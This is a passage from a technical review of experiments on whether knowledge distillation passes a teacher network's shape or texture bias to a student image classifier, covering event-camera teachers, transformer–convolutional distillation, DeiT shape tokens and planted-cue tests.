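Kihara and colleagues found that very fine patterns of noise reduced accuracy by 29.6 points for the independent student, 35.5 for the edge-map student and only 12.2 for the event student. Fine texture consists of similarly small details, so the event student may follow texture less partly because it ignores fine detail, while the edge-map student still uses it on photographs.

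That can't be the full explanation. A ResNet-34 trained on photographs with added noise lost only 16.2 points in this test, but its shape bias was 0.258. Another student learned from a teacher trained on imitation event data, which Kihara and colleagues made by subtracting one slightly shifted and recoloured version of a photograph from another version. This student lost only 10.7 points, but it classified 20.5% of the drawings correctly, fewer than the independent student. Kihara and colleagues don't report its shape bias. A teacher whose input is mostly contours doesn't automatically produce a student that is good at shape.

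The real event recordings also differ from the edge maps because a monitor and a camera sensor altered the pictures. In addition, another group trained the event teacher with its own recipe. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between 0.270 and 0.375, and chance could have too, because each student had only one training run.

### The teacher's own preference

The biggest gap in the event-camera study is that Kihara and colleagues never measured the event teacher's shape bias. Cue-conflict images are ordinary pictures, which this teacher can't process directly. In the stylized experiment, the teacher scored 0.81 and its best student moved about halfway there. Here, the student's 0.375 could reflect most of the teacher's shape preference or only a small part of it. The teacher may even prefer texture, with its student following shape more often for some other reason,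 such as a weaker response to fine detail.

Someone could make the missing measurement by showing the 1,280 cue-conflict images on a monitor and recording them with an event camera, which is how N-ImageNet was made from ImageNet. The edge-map teacher would be even easier to test, because the images need only pass through the Canny method. That teacher could still be influenced by texture. The wrinkles in elephant skin produce edges, so a cat filled with elephant skin would become a cat's outline full of elephant-like lines, and the teacher might well classify that as an elephant. If so, its student's modest shape bias would be less puzzling.

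In this study, matching this teacher made the student more shape-biased than matching an ordinary teacher did. Without the teacher's score, the study can't establish whether the student inherited that preference from the teacher.

### Confidence as another explanation

The event teacher is right less than half the time, so it probably spreads its probability over more classes than an ordinary teacher does. Kihara and colleagues recognize that their student might be responding to this spread instead of the event data, and offer three arguments against that explanation.

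The first argument is that the greyscale and black-and-white teachers should also be less confident than the ordinary one, because their inputs contain less information. This is reasonable but untested, as the study doesn't compare the teachers' confidence. The second argument is that vague labels aren't known to produce such a specific set of changes, including first-layer filters tuned to edges, a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images and better results on new tasks where shape matters. This seems right, but it is less convincing for the shape-bias ratio alone, which can change for many reasons.

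Their last argument is that the student without labels shows the strongest preference for shape. They reason that if vague soft labels merely diluted the training signal, this student should show weaker effects of the event data. But the result also fits the explanation that vague soft labels themselves raise shape bias, because a student that trains only on such labels should then have the highest shape bias.

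The edge-map teacher provides better evidence. It was also fairly inaccurate, scoring 55.82% on its own test images, but its student had a much lower shape bias than the event student. A stricter control would be a teacher trained on ordinary photographs only until it reached about 48% accuracy. Its soft labels would probably be about as vague as the event teacher's, but it wouldn't have learned from event data.

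Another difference, which the study doesn't isolate, is that the teacher's recording is sometimes mirrored or shifted by up to 20 pixels, while the student always sees the plain photograph. The student may therefore have to match answers to slightly different views of the same object, which could encourage it to ignore exact positions. For students of an ordinary teacher, any such mismatch would have come from different alterations.

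### Shuffled photographs

Kihara and colleagues also tested the students on photographs cut into a grid and shuffled. The event student's accuracy fell more steeply than the independent student's as the grid became finer. This would be expected if the event student relied more on the arrangement of an object's parts, and the test doesn't depend on style transfer.

A later pair of ResNet-34s, which trained for longer, shows the size of the difference most clearly. With a grid setting of 4, the independent student kept 71% of its original accuracy and the event student kept 53%. When the pieces were rotated in place instead, the students kept 61% and 45%, respectively.

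However, shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet, and a student that relies more on edges could be disrupted more by them even if it doesn't use the overall shape. Burgert and colleagues' control, which overlays the edges of a shuffled grid on an intact photograph, would help separate the two effects. This would be particularly useful here because the proposed explanation is about edges.

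A ResNet-34 trained directly on both ordinary and stylized images had a higher shape bias (0.428) than the main event student and classified more drawings correctly. But shuffling affected it about as much as it affected the independent student, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that stylized training doesn't make networks more sensitive to an object's overall arrangement. If the shuffling results are sound, the event student acquired a sensitivity to overall arrangement that a student of a stylized teacher might not, even if the event student's shape bias is lower.

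### Other architectures and longer training

The effect also appears in convolutional networks other than ResNet-34. Kihara and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base and RepLKNet31B, training an event teacher with each architecture. They plot cue-conflict results by category for VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base. In both, the event students shifted clearly towards shape, but the paper gives no overall scores to compare with 0.375. The steeper loss of accuracy under shuffling appeared in all four architectures.

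The cost in accuracy varied a great deal:

| Architecture | Event teacher on recordings | Independent student | Event student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 52.42% | 81.50% | 78.40% |
| RepLKNet31B | 51.61% | 83.45% | 76.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.11% | 78.16% | 67.47% |
| VGG-16 | 42.13% | 69.01% | 55.90% |

ConvNeXt-Base is the most useful of these for studying inheritance. Its student lost only about 3 points of accuracy, so that loss is less likely to explain a shift towards shape. The VGG-16 result is much less convincing because that student lost 13 points, and the version trained without labels reached only 24.14%.

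The size of the benefit may also depend on how well the independent student was trained. Kihara and colleagues trained new ResNet-34s for 300 passes through the data instead of 120, with stronger measures against overfitting. The independent student's accuracy on photographs rose to 75.92% and the event student's to 70.80%. On drawings, the event student's advantage shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0, mainly because the independent student improved. They didn't report shape bias for the new pair, so it's unclear how much of the difference between 0.212 and 0.375 would remain.

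### Training on photographs and edges together

Two earlier methods were also meant to make image networks use shape, by aligning them with networks that take edges as input. In ordinary distillation the teacher is already trained, but in these methods both networks start untrained and learn at the same time.

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, trained a pair of ResNet-18s this way. One received photographs, and the other received the same photographs after a Sobel filter, which measures how quickly brightness changes at each point. Each network learned from the true labels and was also pulled towards the other. For the image network, the loss was:

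loss = classification loss + λ · KL(image network ‖ edge network) + γ · squared difference between their features

The KL term aligns the predictions of the image and edge networks, and the last term aligns their internal features. The edge network was trained with the same kind of loss, with the roles reversed. Only the image network was used after training.

Gowda and colleagues tested for texture bias by training networks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and measuring their accuracy on versions of its pictures in four painting-like styles, applied at different strengths. The aligned network was more accurate than one trained alone. They averaged their results over three training runs, more than either cue-conflict study did.

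This test differs from the cue-conflict test because the shape and texture in each picture don't point to two different classes. A stylized picture of a dog has an unusual texture, but not that of a cat or an elephant. A network could do better because it relies more on shape, or because it tolerates altered pictures better in general. Gowda and colleagues also tinted each class of training photographs a different colour and removed the tints for testing. The aligned network again did better than the ordinary one, which shows that it depends less on colour, but not necessarily more on shape.

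Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *LSFSL*, adapted the method to few-shot learning, in which a network must recognize new classes from one or a few labelled examples. They used two ResNet-12s, again with photographs and Sobel edges as inputs. In tests with five new classes from miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, alignment raised accuracy from 62.02% to 64.67% with one example per class and from 79.64% to 81.79% with five. Their texture test also used increasingly stylized pictures, so it has the same limitation.

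Padmanabhan and colleagues aligned the two networks in both directions because they noticed that the edge network needed some texture information to generalize well. That makes sense for accuracy, but it complicates any claim that the image network inherited a preference for shape, since much of any similarity between the two may come from changes in the edge network. Kihara and colleagues avoided this problem in their edge-map experiment by freezing a trained edge network before the image network started learning from it. Their student improved considerably on drawings, but its shape bias rose only from 0.212 to 0.270, so we can't infer how the jointly trained networks would score on cue-conflict images from their better accuracy on stylized pictures.

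## Experiments across architectures: transformers teaching convolutional networks, and the reverse

Vision transformers tend to classify images by shape more often than convolutional networks do, even when they train only on ordinary photographs. This makes them attractive teachers of shape, because they don't give up accuracy for it as the stylized ResNet-50 did. But when Ojha and colleagues used one as a teacher, its convolutional students relied on texture as much as before. Experiments with convolutional teachers and transformer students found some transfer, though most measured something other than shape bias.

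### A vision transformer teaching ResNet-18

The teacher was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It had a shape bias of 0.615 and an accuracy of 75.91%, about the same accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-50. The student was again a ResNet-18, and both networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Student | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.21 | 70.04% |
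| Output matching | 0.20 | 70.39% |
| Feature matching (Hint) | 0.22 | 70.59% |
| Contrastive matching (CRD) | 0.21 | 70.58% |

Each distilled student's shape bias was within 0.01 of the independent student's, which is about the variation between training runs. But all three were slightly more accurate than the independent student, so distillation did have some effect.

Ojha and colleagues matched the last features before the classifier, after arranging the transformer's 49 patch outputs in a 7 × 7 grid like the ResNet's. Unconstrained later layers therefore can't explain why feature matching failed here, though they may explain why it failed with the stylized teacher, where it constrained only a middle layer. The researchers concluded that the differences between the two architectures are too large for current distillation methods to overcome.

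### Other explanations for the missing transfer

The student of the stylized ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 0.50, but it had learned mostly from its teacher and lost almost nine points of accuracy. For the transformer, Ojha and colleagues list only one weighting for output matching, 0.2 on the teacher and 1.0 on the labels. This is closer to the setting that gave a shape bias of 0.26 with the stylized teacher (assuming, as seems likely, that the paper swaps the weights of its two stylized settings). The fairer comparison is therefore between that 0.26 and the shape bias of 0.20 in the transformer's student.

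The transformer also had less shape bias to pass on than the stylized teacher (0.615 against 0.81). The student that scored 0.26 had closed about 8% of the gap to its teacher, and closing the same share of the gap to the transformer would give a score of about 0.24. The actual score was 0.04 lower, which isn't much larger than the sampling error with only 1,200 conflict images.

The teachers also differ in accuracy on ordinary photographs. The stylized ResNet-50 gets about 40% of them wrong and the transformer about 24%. The outputs of a teacher that makes more errors may contain more information about the cues it uses, whereas an accurate transformer's outputs may look much like those of any accurate classifier.

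A convolutional teacher with a shape bias near 0.6, used with the same weights, would help separate architecture from these other differences. Ojha and colleagues did not train one, but it should be possible to do so by adjusting the mix of stylized and ordinary training images, since the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both had a shape bias of only 0.35.

Their experiment with adversarial images is better evidence that architecture matters. They altered images to fool each teacher and measured the share that also fooled its ResNet-18 students:

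| Teacher | Independent student | Output matching | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |

Distillation raised the share by 4 to 13 percentage points with the convolutional teachers, but changed it by no more than 2 with the transformer. A low weight on the transformer's outputs probably doesn't explain the difference, because VGG-19's outputs had an even lower weight (0.1, against 0.9 for the labels). This reasoning fails if the paper also swaps those two weights.

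An adversarial image exploits fine details of how a network computes its answer, and those details may be the hardest thing for a different architecture to copy. A general preference for outlines could be easier to transfer.

The results for colour follow the same pattern as those for adversarial images. At one strength of colour change, the independent ResNet-18's prediction stayed the same for 60.8% of photographs. Output matching raised this to 75.3% with a colour-trained ResNet-50 as teacher, but to only 62.5% with the transformer Swin-Tiny. An ordinary ResNet-50 teacher had also produced a small gain, about 3 points, in a similar test, so the gain from Swin-Tiny may not be specific to that teacher.

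A transformer teacher can influence a transformer student. A Swin-Tiny trained to match the outputs of the larger Swin-Base gave the same answer as its teacher on 42.6% of cue-conflict images, compared with 37.3% for a Swin-Tiny trained independently. However, this pair used a weight of 0.9 on the teacher, and the extra shared answers could have followed either shape or texture.

### Comparing internal features

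Ojha and colleagues' comparison of internal features, in which distillation made ResNet-18's layers more like those of ResNet-50 but not those of Swin-Tiny, used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar. In its common linear form, it works as follows:

1. Run the same images through both networks and record the features at one layer of each.
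2. Subtract each feature's average over the images.
3. For every pair of images i and j, multiply their features together and add up the results. This gives a table of similarities K for one network and L for the other.
4. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two layers with different numbers of features can still score highly. If both place a cat close to a fox and far from an elephant, the score rises regardless of how each layer encodes the animals.

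Features were recorded at seven roughly corresponding places in the teacher and student. With the ResNet-50 teacher, output matching raised the scores more than middle-layer matching did. With the Swin-Tiny teacher, the scores stayed low everywhere before the output.

Swin-Tiny restricts much of its attention to local windows, so in that respect it is closer to a convolutional network than ViT-B/32 is. If even Swin-Tiny's student didn't develop similar internal features, a student of ViT-B/32 seems unlikely to have done so.

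But two networks could share a shape bias even if their internal features differ. The test photographs were ordinary, so a network could group them by shape or texture. Applying Tartaglini and colleagues' triplet test to each layer would show which of the two it relies on more.

### A shape token for transformer students

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) instead used a convolutional network to teach transformers. The teacher was the stylized ResNet-50, and the students were DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small, from a family of vision transformers that can train on ImageNet alone.

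A transformer of this kind usually has a class token, an extra list of numbers that passes through the network alongside the image patches. Self-attention lets it collect information from the patches, and a classifier at the end turns it into an answer. DeiT can add a distillation token, which works the same way but learns to match a teacher's answer instead of the true label. Naseer and colleagues used the stylized ResNet-50 as the teacher for this extra token and called it a shape token. The network could then give two answers for each image from the same patches:

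| Network | Teacher | Token | Accuracy on photographs | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, stylized images | None | Class | 40.5% | 0.87 |
| DeiT-Tiny, distilled | Stylized ResNet-50 | Class | 71.8% | 0.35 |
| DeiT-Tiny, distilled | Stylized ResNet-50 | Shape | 63.4% | 0.44 |
| DeiT-Small, stylized images | None | Class | 52.5% | 0.93 |
| DeiT-Small, distilled | Stylized ResNet-50 | Class | 75.3% | 0.39 |
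| DeiT-Small, distilled | Stylized ResNet-50 | Shape | 67.7% | 0.47 |

The distilled students showed about half as much shape bias as the students without a teacher, but the difference may come from their training images. The students without a teacher trained on stylized images, which push any network towards shape, while the distilled students probably trained on ordinary photographs. Naseer and colleagues don't say so, and their caption describes every network in the table as trained on stylized images, but the distilled networks classify ordinary photographs far too accurately to have trained only on stylized ones. Using its class token, for example, the distilled DeiT-Tiny classified 71.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 40.5% for the version trained only on stylized images. If the distilled students did see some stylized images, part of their shape bias could come from those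 images instead of the teacher.

The right baseline is an ordinary DeiT of the same size, trained on photographs without a teacher. Naseer and colleagues plot the shape bias of such networks but leave it out of their table. It is higher than that of convolutional networks of similar size. Wen and colleagues measured a shape bias of 0.377 in an ordinary small vision transformer. That network was trained differently, but its score is so close to the 0.39 of DeiT-Small's class token that the stylized teacher may not have changed the token's shape bias at all.

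Comparing the two tokens avoids some of these problems, because they are part of the same network and were trained on the same images. The shape token's shape bias was higher than the class token's by 0.09 in DeiT-Tiny and 0.08 in DeiT-Small, about a fifth of the gap between the class token and the teacher in each case. This suggests that a convolutional teacher can pass some preference for shape to a transformer. The comparison would understate the teacher's influence if the teacher also affected the class token through the features that both tokens use.

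However, the shape tokens were about 8 points less accurate than the class tokens, and less accurate networks often have a higher shape bias anyway. The experiment needs a second DeiT whose convolutional teacher is also only about 60% accurate but was not trained on stylized images. If that model's distillation token followed shape as often as the shape token did, the teacher's stylized training would not be the cause.

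Naseer and colleagues also cite the difference between the tokens as evidence. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The class and shape tokens had an average similarity of 0.35 in DeiT-Tiny and 0.68 in DeiT-Small. In the ordinary versions of these models, the class and distillation tokens had similarities of 0.96 and 0.94, respectively.

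The two tokens clearly learned different things, but not necessarily about shape. An ordinary DeiT teacher usually agrees with the true label, so both tokens have nearly the same task. The stylized ResNet-50 often disagrees with the label, which could itself make the tokens differ. The tokens were also much more alike in DeiT-Small than in DeiT-Tiny, although the difference in shape bias was almost the same in both models, so token similarity seems a poor guide to cue preference.

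They also tested how well each network's attention picked out the main object in a photograph, using the Jaccard index, which divides the area shared by two regions by the total area they cover:

| | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| Stylized training | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| Distilled, class token | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Distilled, shape token | 42.2 | 42.4 |

This table does include ordinary DeiTs. The distilled students' attention matched the objects better than theirs, even for the class token, so distillation seems to have changed more than the new token. But attention to an object isn't the same as attention to its shape. DeiT-Tiny with stylized training had a shape bias of 0.87, yet its attention matched the objects less well than the ordinary version's. Ignoring the background can also be enough to raise a network's cue-conflict score. Without a DeiT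 distilled from an ordinary teacher, it's hard to tell whether the improvement has anything to do with shape.

The DeiTs trained on stylized images could provide the missing control for Ojha and colleagues' experiment. Their shape biases, 0.87 and 0.93, are at least as high as the stylized ResNet-50's. If one of them taught a ResNet-18 with a high weight on the teacher's outputs, and the student's shape bias still didn't change, the case for an architectural barrier would be much stronger.

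### Passing on an architecture's built-in tendencies

*Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) tested whether a student can learn tendencies that come from its teacher's architecture. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learning method favour some solutions over others.

One of their experiments used a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which gives every pixel its own separate weights. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can recognize a digit that has moved. An MLP has to learn each position separately. Abnar and colleagues trained both on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on digits that had been resized or shifted. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs, at a temperature of 5, and the figures are averages over four runs:

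| Student | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| MLP | MLP | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| MLP | Convolutional | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional | MLP | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 99.1% | 95.1% | 97.8% |

The MLP teacher controls for the general effect of distillation. It accounts for 4.5 points of the MLP student's 11-point gain on resized digits, but only about 2 of the 14 points gained on shifted digits. The rest depended on having a convolutional teacher. The student saw no altered digits during distillation, so this extra gain must have come from the convolutional teacher's outputs on ordinary ones. Still, the student got only about half of the shifted digits right, far fewer than its teacher.

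Distillation in the other direction, from an MLP to a convolutional network, transferred almost nothing. The student classified 97.6% of shifted digits correctly, compared with 37.3% for independent MLPs, because its architecture kept it from acquiring the teacher's weakness.

This may not support Ojha and colleagues' explanation, even though their student was also convolutional. Tolerance of shifts follows fairly directly from using the same filters everywhere in the image, but a preference for texture doesn't, since training on stylized images can reverse it.

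Abnar and colleagues' other experiment, on language, may be a closer parallel. It compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where a nearby noun suggests the wrong one. Among networks trained to predict the next word, independent LSTMs scored 94.0% and independent transformers 91.9%, averaged across groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns.

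The teacher's architecture affected both kinds of student. A transformer student scored 93.0% with an LSTM teacher and 89.6% with a transformer teacher, while an LSTM student scored 92.8% and 90.8%, respectively. An LSTM's design makes the right solution easier to find but doesn't guarantee it, so the student can still move away from that solution. A convolutional network's preference for texture also seems to be a tendency that training can change, so a transformer might be able to teach it to prefer shape.

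Abnar and colleagues also found that the MLP's last hidden layer became more like the convolutional teacher's, and that the MLP's errors overlapped more with the teacher's. The increased similarity in features contrasts with the low CKA scores for Swin-Tiny and ResNet-18. Perhaps similarity was easier to produce in the layer just before the output of small networks that learned only from the teacher. The error comparison uses raw counts, which, unlike kappa, don't correct for accuracy.

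### The cost of a convolutional teacher

A transformer might also inherit a convolutional teacher's limitations. Zhao, Song and Liang (2023), in *Cumulative Spatial Knowledge Distillation for Vision Transformers*, argue that such a teacher helps early in training but hinders the transformer later. They reason that a transformer can relate distant parts of an image in ways its teacher can't, and that once it can correctly classify images the teacher gets wrong, the teacher's answers pull it towards errors.

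Their alternative, CSKD, gives each part of the image its own target. A convolutional network normally averages its final features over all positions before it classifies the image. Without the averaging, it makes a separate prediction for each position. The transformer's patches at that position learn to give whichever class scores highest in this sum:

α · teacher's prediction at this position + (1 − α) · teacher's prediction for the whole image

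During training, α falls from 1 to 0. At first, the target for a patch of leaves behind a cat might be whatever label the teacher assigns to the leaves. By the end, the target for every patch is the label the teacher assigns to the whole photograph, such as "cat".

DeiT-Small reached 81.2% accuracy with ordinary distillation from a convolutional network. Adding only the local predictions raised this to 81.6%, adding only the whole-image prediction gave 81.4%, and combining them in fixed proportions gave 81.5%. Shifting gradually from local to whole-image predictions gave 82.3%. The schedule clearly helped, but this doesn't show that the original teacher was harmful late in training. DearKD, an earlier method that stops using the teacher partway through, reached 81.5%, only slightly better than using the teacher throughout.

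Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between patches that attended to one another. In the later layers of the largest model, this distance was greater with CSKD than with ordinary DeiT distillation. Both networks had a convolutional teacher, and the comparison did not include a transformer trained without a teacher. It therefore shows that CSKD encourages longer-range attention, but not that ordinary distillation had reduced it.

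They did not measure shape bias, and their method's effect on it is hard to predict. Labelling small regions could encourage a student to use texture, as BagNets do. But each position in the teacher's last layer draws on a large area of the image, so even the teacher's local predictions could depend on shape.

Comparing DeiT with and without a convolutional teacher on the cue-conflict images would test more directly whether the teacher makes a transformer more texture-biased. Both versions would need to train on the same images for the same number of passes. An experimenter should score distilled DeiT's two tokens separately as well as together, because the model normally averages their outputs, which could hide a texture bias present only in the distillation token.

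### Matching features position by position

Output matching may transfer little between architectures because a classifier's output does not record where features were in the image. Choi, Park and Cho (2026) tested this idea in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, using ResNet-56, a small convolutional network, to teach DeiT-Tiny transformers on small datasets.

Choi and colleagues keep the teacher's features in their original grid. For each stage of the teacher, they take a weighted average of the outputs of all the student transformer's layers, with weights learned during training, and arrange it in the same grid. An extra module emphasizes useful features and lets each position in the student's grid draw on the teacher's grid. The loss penalizes squared differences from the teacher at every position, before and after the module is applied. After training, they discard the teacher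 and the module, leaving an ordinary transformer.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Output matching | 69.1% | 49.0% |
| Contrastive matching (CRD) | 68.6% | 49.1% |
| Earlier position-by-position matching | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Grid-preserving method | 82.4% | 70.3% |

Output matching and contrastive matching improved accuracy a little on CIFAR-100 and slightly reduced it on Flowers-102, a set of about 8,000 flower photographs. Both methods that kept positions intact produced large gains.

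To test whether positions were responsible for the gain, Choi and colleagues shuffled the teacher's grid, using the same rearrangement for every image. The student kept the extra module and received the same features, but in the wrong places. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.4% to 68.4%, which is about the accuracy reached with output matching. The gain over the student without a teacher shrank from 17.3 points to 3.3.

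This is a strong control for the effect of the extra module. It gives slightly less clear evidence about what the student learned, because shuffling the target has a second effect besides removing information about position. It also trains the part of the student that processes a cat's ear to reproduce the teacher's features for, say, the tail, which could interfere with learning.

On a set of bird photographs, the student's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 48.4%, even though its teacher scored only 36.4%. Copying the teacher's answers could not have produced that result, so the student must have learned something more general from the teacher's features.

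Choi and colleagues suggest that this was a convolutional way of organizing space. They compared the students' features before and after shifting, resizing or rotating an image, and found them nearly as stable as a convolutional network's. Shifting is the most relevant test, because convolution alone doesn't make a network tolerant of rotation or resizing. The student with the shuffled grid would also be a useful comparison here, because if its features were just as stable, the cause would probably be distillation in general.

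These experiments measure accuracy and stability, not preference for shape or texture. If the student learned its teacher's local features along with their positions, it may have become more texture-biased, since ordinary ResNets tend to favour texture. With a teacher trained on stylized images, the same method might make the student more shape-biased. It would also avoid a weakness of the shape-token experiment, in which the student learned from the teacher's answers and had to infer which parts of the image had produced them.

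## Experiments with planted cues and known dataset biases

An experimenter can swap a planted cue, such as a small digit in the corner of every photograph, without changing the rest of the image, so any change in the classifier's prediction must come from the cue. Cue-conflict images, by contrast, change an object's background, and sometimes its contours, along with its texture. The experimenter also decides whether the teacher's images, the student's images or both contain the planted cue, and so has a good idea of what the teacher relies on before distillation starts.

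Some existing datasets allow a similar test because they happen to contain a misleading cue that researchers have labelled in every image.

### When two networks share a mechanism

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a paper for a 2023 workshop, proposed a definition of what a student might share with its teacher. They treat an image as the product of a list of properties z, such as the object's shape and its background. A network f uses mechanism I, which is a subset of those properties, on an image if

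f(image made from z′) = f(image made from z) for every z′ that agrees with z on I

This means that changing the properties outside I does not change the output. If a network gives the same output for a flamingo on any background, but a different one when the shape changes, its mechanism is shape. Two networks are "mechanistically similar" if the same changes leave their outputs unchanged, even if they compute those outputs in completely different ways.

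A network that answers "flamingo" to everything satisfies the definition for every choice of I, so only the smallest set that satisfies it is informative. The definition is also all or nothing. In the two-cue example, the shape-based teacher and the texture-based student both respond to both cues, so by this definition they share a mechanism even though they disagree about the cat with elephant skin. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues instead removed cues from the test images and used two graded measures, the student's accuracy and its KL divergence from the teacher.

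### A box, an item of clothing and a photograph

Wu and colleagues built their images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They attached a picture of clothing to each photograph, with one type of clothing for each class. They also replaced part of the photograph with a box of random pixels, whose position depended on the class. A network could therefore identify the class from the photograph, the clothing or the position of the box.

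These three cues can be combined into seven datasets with at least one cue each. Wu and colleagues trained teachers and students on all 49 pairings of these datasets and tested every student on all seven, with three runs of each. Teachers and students were all ResNet-18s, and the students learned from their teachers without true labels.

They compared ordinary output matching with contrastive matching and a third method, Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The extra loss is the squared difference between the two networks' tables:

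loss = KL(teacher ‖ student) + ‖student's Jacobian − teacher's Jacobian‖²

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) shows that matching Jacobians is equivalent to distillation on images with added noise. For a linear teacher, the Jacobian of the logit is the teacher's weights, so matching it on one image would be enough to recover the preference for shape in the two-cue example. In a deep network, the Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes to each training image, so it doesn't cover a change as large as moving a box across the picture.

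When the box was in both the teacher's and the student's images, a student trained by output matching learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph and the clothing, as did the teacher. The student may not have inherited this from the teacher, because the box also predicted the class in the student's own images. The teacher had learned to use the box without a teacher of its own, and an independent ResNet-18 would very probably have done the same.

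Students could also learn a cue that their teacher was not trained on. If the teacher had learned to use the box and the student's images contained both the box and the clothing, the student could learn to recognize the class from the clothing alone, by associating the teacher's correct answers with the clothing. The student's images therefore influenced which cue it used to reproduce the teacher's answers.

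Jacobian matching made a small difference, mostly when the teacher's and student's datasets had little in common. Students trained with it learned less about cues that appeared only in their own images and were more likely to match the teacher on cues missing from those images. However, the KL divergence between their outputs and the teacher's fell when the two datasets were identical but rose when they differed.

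Contrastive matching gave the lowest divergence from the teacher in every combination, and it strongly suppressed the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. But it reduced accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of passes and suggest that longer training might remove this drop.

The low divergence is less impressive if these students learned less. Suppose the teacher is almost certain of one of the ten classes. A student that gives every class 10% has a divergence of about 2.3, while a student that has confidently learned a different cue and gives the teacher's class 0.1% has a divergence of about 6.9. The first student has the lower divergence even though it hasn't learned any of the cues. Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from these datasets.

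### An unfair teacher

In the box experiment, the student could have learned to rely on the cue by itself. In a test with FairFace, a collection of face photographs from seven racial groups, Ojha and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the teacher and student different training images. Both networks were ResNet-20s trained to classify gender.

In one experiment, researchers chose the racial mix of the student's training images so that a student trained without a teacher would be about equally accurate for every group. They chose the teacher's mix to make the teacher unfair. The teacher was more accurate on average than the first student, but did relatively badly on one group. The researchers then trained a second student on the fairer mix to match the teacher's outputs. It was more accurate overall than the first student, but the improvement was smaller for the group on which the teacher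 did badly, so distillation made the student's accuracy less equal across groups.

This is better evidence of inheritance than the box experiment, because the student's own images didn't push it towards the unfairness. But the test measures a gap in accuracy without identifying a cue behind it. The teacher's soft labels may have been less useful for faces it often got wrong. That group might also gain less from any teacher, since earlier work that Ojha and colleagues cite found that distillation can help some categories more than others. A second teacher, trained on the fairer mix, would have tested this.

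### Teachers that ignore a planted digit

Engineers often want a teacher that ignores a misleading cue to produce a student that ignores it too. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this happens using five kinds of wading bird from ImageNet. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the student's training photographs, always a 0 for spoonbills, a 1 for flamingos and so on. The digits in the test photographs were random. The teachers were standard ImageNet networks that had learned to classify without the digits and almost completely ignored them.

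The table compares students trained without digits and students trained with a digit in every photograph. SubDistill is a method that matches the teacher at four layers as well as at the output. A student that guessed, or that followed only the digit, would score about 20%:

| Teacher → student | Teacher, with digits | Output matching, no digits | Output matching, with digits | SubDistill, no digits | SubDistill, with digits |
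|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → smaller ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 96.8% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 24.0% | 96.4% | 58.3% |

In the last two rows, the output-matching students came close to following the digit alone, even though their teachers ignored it. They couldn't have learned this from true labels, because the loss didn't include any. Every flamingo in the student's images carried a 1, and the teacher called nearly all of them flamingos, so the digit predicted the teacher's answers almost perfectly. Small differences in the teacher's confidence were the student's only evidence that the bird mattered and the digit didn't.

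Chormai and colleagues also added digits to only half of the training and test photographs. Output matching gave accuracies of 83.9%, 62.7% and 72.7% for the three pairs. If these students classified about 90% of the photographs without digits correctly, they were right on roughly 78%, 35% and 55% of those with digits. The students in the second and third pairs had probably learned to recognize birds but still classified many of the photographs with digits by the digit.

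Matching several layers was not enough by itself. Three other methods that match several layers reached between 52% and 62% for the ResNet pair when every photograph had a digit, and between 24% and 31% for the other two pairs. SubDistill first finds the directions in the teacher's features that matter most for telling the five birds apart, then aligns the student's features with them. This may make it harder for the student to use features that encode the digit.

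To check what the students relied on, Chormai and colleagues divided each photograph into 16 squares. They swapped the digit for a different one, or replaced one of the other squares with a plain colour, and recorded how the output changed. When every photograph used to train the students contained a digit, SubDistill was the only method tested this way whose students relied on broadly the same squares as the teacher.

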